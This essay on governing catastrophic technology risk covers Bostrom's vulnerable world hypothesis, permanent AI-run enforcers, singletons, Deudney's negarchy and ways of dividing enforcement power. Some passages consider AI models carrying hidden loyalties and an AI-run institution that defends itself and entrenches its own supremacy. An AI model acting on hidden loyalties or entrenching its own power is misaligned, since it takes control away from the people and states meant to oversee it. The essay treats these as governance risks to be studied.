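Bostrom has made the best-known argument for taking these risks. He compares inventing new technologies to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been beneficial or mixed, but a "black ball" would by default destroy the civilisation that invented it. An easy way to make a deadly plague at home might be one.

His vulnerable world hypothesis, quoted in *On the vulnerable world hypothesis*, is that continued technological development will at some point make "the devastation of civilization extremely likely" unless humanity leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states have little capacity to prevent individuals from committing terrible crimes, the world can't reliably solve its worst coordination problems, and people have a wide range of motives. Devastation means an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of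 the world's population, or a fall in global output of more than half lasting over a decade.

Bostrom treats the truth of the hypothesis as an open question. *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* includes a passage in which he says that surveillance and global governance would protect against many such dangers, and that the strength of this reason to favor them is "roughly proportional" to the probability that the hypothesis is true. He also discusses the dangers of mass surveillance, though critics sometimes read him as demanding it now.

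How much an enforcer would have to monitor depends on who could cause a disaster. It could concentrate on governments and large companies if only they could build the dangerous technology, but it would have to watch everyone if a few people could build it in a garage. A treaty on large data centres addresses rivalry between states, so the possibility that someone could make a plague at home is not a reason to give that treaty's enforcer more power.

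The gain in safety also has to outweigh the danger from the enforcer. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose there is a 10% chance that the hypothesis is true, and a global enforcer would prevent devastation in 80% of those cases, removing 8 percentage points of risk. If the enforcer had a 5% chance of becoming a tyranny, creating it would be worthwhile if tyranny were as bad as devastation, but not if tyranny were twice as bad. The comparison depends heavily on how long a bad enforcer could last, since a society might recover from the loss of 15% of its people.

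### An enforcer that never ends

The AI-run institution imagined in *AGI and Lock-in* could last for millions of years only if most of the world's economic and military powers created it and let it defend itself. Human regimes usually change because rulers die, successors disagree or soldiers refuse orders. An institution run by AI systems could avoid all three. If no one contested its economic dominance, it could build loyal AI systems that far outnumbered everyone else, which would make it easy to watch possible rivals.

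The paper suggests that such an institution might need only enough surveillance to stop others from building weapons of mass destruction, creating an institution of similar strength, or settling space beyond its reach. The first is the task of an enforcer of a weapons ban, while the other two protect the enforcer's supremacy, which is Bostrom's first mark of a singleton. An enforcer built to last would therefore have a reason to become a singleton, even if its treaty covered only weapons.

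Permanence could also be useful. According to the paper, the same methods might preserve liberal democracy, and an institution could be designed so that only certain people's decisions could change it. A treaty could use this to make the enforcer protect the parties' right to amend its mandate or dismiss it. The parties would then have to be very careful about who held that right.

Mistakes would be harder to correct under a singleton than in a world of separate states. Bostrom observes that when one state ruins its economy, people can emigrate, other states can overtake it, and reformers can point to better-run neighbours. A bad singleton would remove all of these remedies. A good singleton might deliberately preserve a variety of societies, but people could not count on getting one.

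A small group might also capture the enforcer. A dictator normally needs thousands of soldiers and officials to obey, and they sometimes refuse. Someone who controlled an armed AI enforcer would need far fewer accomplices.

A reader commenting on the critique of Plan A argues that any plan for managing AI without concentrating power has a similar version that does concentrate it, and that the governments and companies in charge would rationally choose that version. This is too strong as a general rule, because those in charge may be rivals who block each other's attempts to take control. It is more convincing where their interests coincide. The American and Chinese governments might disagree over almost every clause of a treaty and still both like an enforcer that helped them watch their own citizens. Plan A's co-author says the team tried hard to avoid such an outcome by spreading advanced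 AI among more companies and countries and letting the public see how developers train it. He also concedes that the two governments could start with the plan and switch to a more authoritarian version.

### Restraint without a world state

Some scholars think the world can escape anarchy without creating a ruler. In *On Wells, World Government, and Our Possibly Dystopian Space Future*, Deudney (2016) agrees that nuclear weapons have made anarchy too dangerous, but distinguishes a world government from a world state. States traditionally formed when one group conquered its neighbours, or when several groups united against an outside enemy. Nuclear weapons make conquest very difficult, and Earth has no outside enemy. He therefore expects any world government to consist of increasingly binding mutual restraints, along with smaller arsenals that take longer to use.

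He has proposed that a global agency hold part of the launch codes for nuclear weapons and release them only when agreed conditions are met. A government would need the agency's consent to fire its missiles, but the agency would have no power to fire them itself. An AI treaty could copy this by requiring two codes for a large training run, one from the host state and one from the enforcer. The enforcer could refuse a run but not order one. This is much safer than giving the enforcer weapons, though it could still do a state great harm by refusing all of that state's requests.

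*The Philadelphian system* calls this sort of order "negarchy", a structure between anarchy and hierarchy that protects people from despotism at home as well as from war. Its historical example is the American Union from 1787 to 1861, which shows that states can bind themselves together for decades without a dominant centre. But the Union ended in civil war, and a civil war in a union of nuclear powers would be much worse.

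Craig doubts that rival powers would accept Deudney's restraints. In 1946 neither Washington nor Moscow would disarm for good without conclusive proof that the other had done the same, and a loose set of institutions could not provide that proof. He also thinks illiberal states would see those institutions as a "Pax Americana", a peace on American terms. In his view, only an authoritative world government could reassure everyone permanently, but states will not accept one that a single country dominates.

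An AI enforcer is supposed to solve this problem by exercising force that belongs to no country. It can't do so yet, because it would almost certainly be built on an American or Chinese model, and nobody can prove that such a model is free of hidden loyalties. Until somebody can, Deudney's approach seems better for AI, since states can add restraints one at a time and survive a mistake in any of them. He is not optimistic, though. He once thought the use of nuclear weapons might shock the world into reform, but now fears it would lead to further arms races and nuclear use.

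### What it costs to divide the power

The parties could try to make an enforcer strong enough to stop a violator but too weak to rule. Suppose that force simply adds up and that five states have one unit each. An enforcer with two units could defeat any one of them, but all five together could defeat it. With two superpowers of one unit each, the enforcer would need between one and two units. If one state had five units and its rival had one, the enforcer would need between five and six, which leaves little room for error. The states would also have to be willing to fight together, and nuclear weapons make these calculations unreliable because even a losing state can destroy its enemy's cities.

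Another approach is to give monitoring, judgement and enforcement to separate bodies, so that no single body can punish a state. Each extra body makes punishment less certain, so for a given penalty, a treaty can have fewer of them when states gain more by cheating. Suppose the penalty is a loss of 50, and each body independently approves a justified penalty 80% of the time. If cheating gains a state 10, the chance of punishment must exceed 20% to deter it, which allows up to seven bodies. If cheating gains 30, the chance must exceed 60%, which allows only two.

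A design published in 2026 is meant to avoid this drawback by letting states act without the central body's permission. An international organisation would run most of the world's advanced computing at a few sites, and could punish members by restricting their access to AI. Separately, a minority of members, perhaps 30%, could switch off computing infrastructure remotely. As a last resort, powerful states could bomb the data centres, which would be built far from cities for that reason. States would therefore still have ways to stop a small group that captured the organisation.

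The low threshold for using the off switches would strengthen deterrence. If each of 20 members independently had a 40% chance of supporting action against a real violator, the chance of getting the required six votes would be about 87%, compared with 13% for a majority of 11. But any six allied states could also switch off an innocent rival's computers, or threaten to do so unless it gave them what they wanted. A higher threshold would protect the rival but give up much of the deterrence.

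The option to bomb has a different drawback, because the organisation could not force the strongest states to obey. Those states would keep their weapons, so the organisation would lack Weber's monopoly and would not be a world state. It would have to rely on their need for its computers and AI models, and that need would shrink if a state had hidden its own chips or stolen the models. Accepting this weakness is probably wise while nobody can show that an enforcer is trustworthy, but it means the treaty could not stop a breach that a superpower was prepared to fight for.
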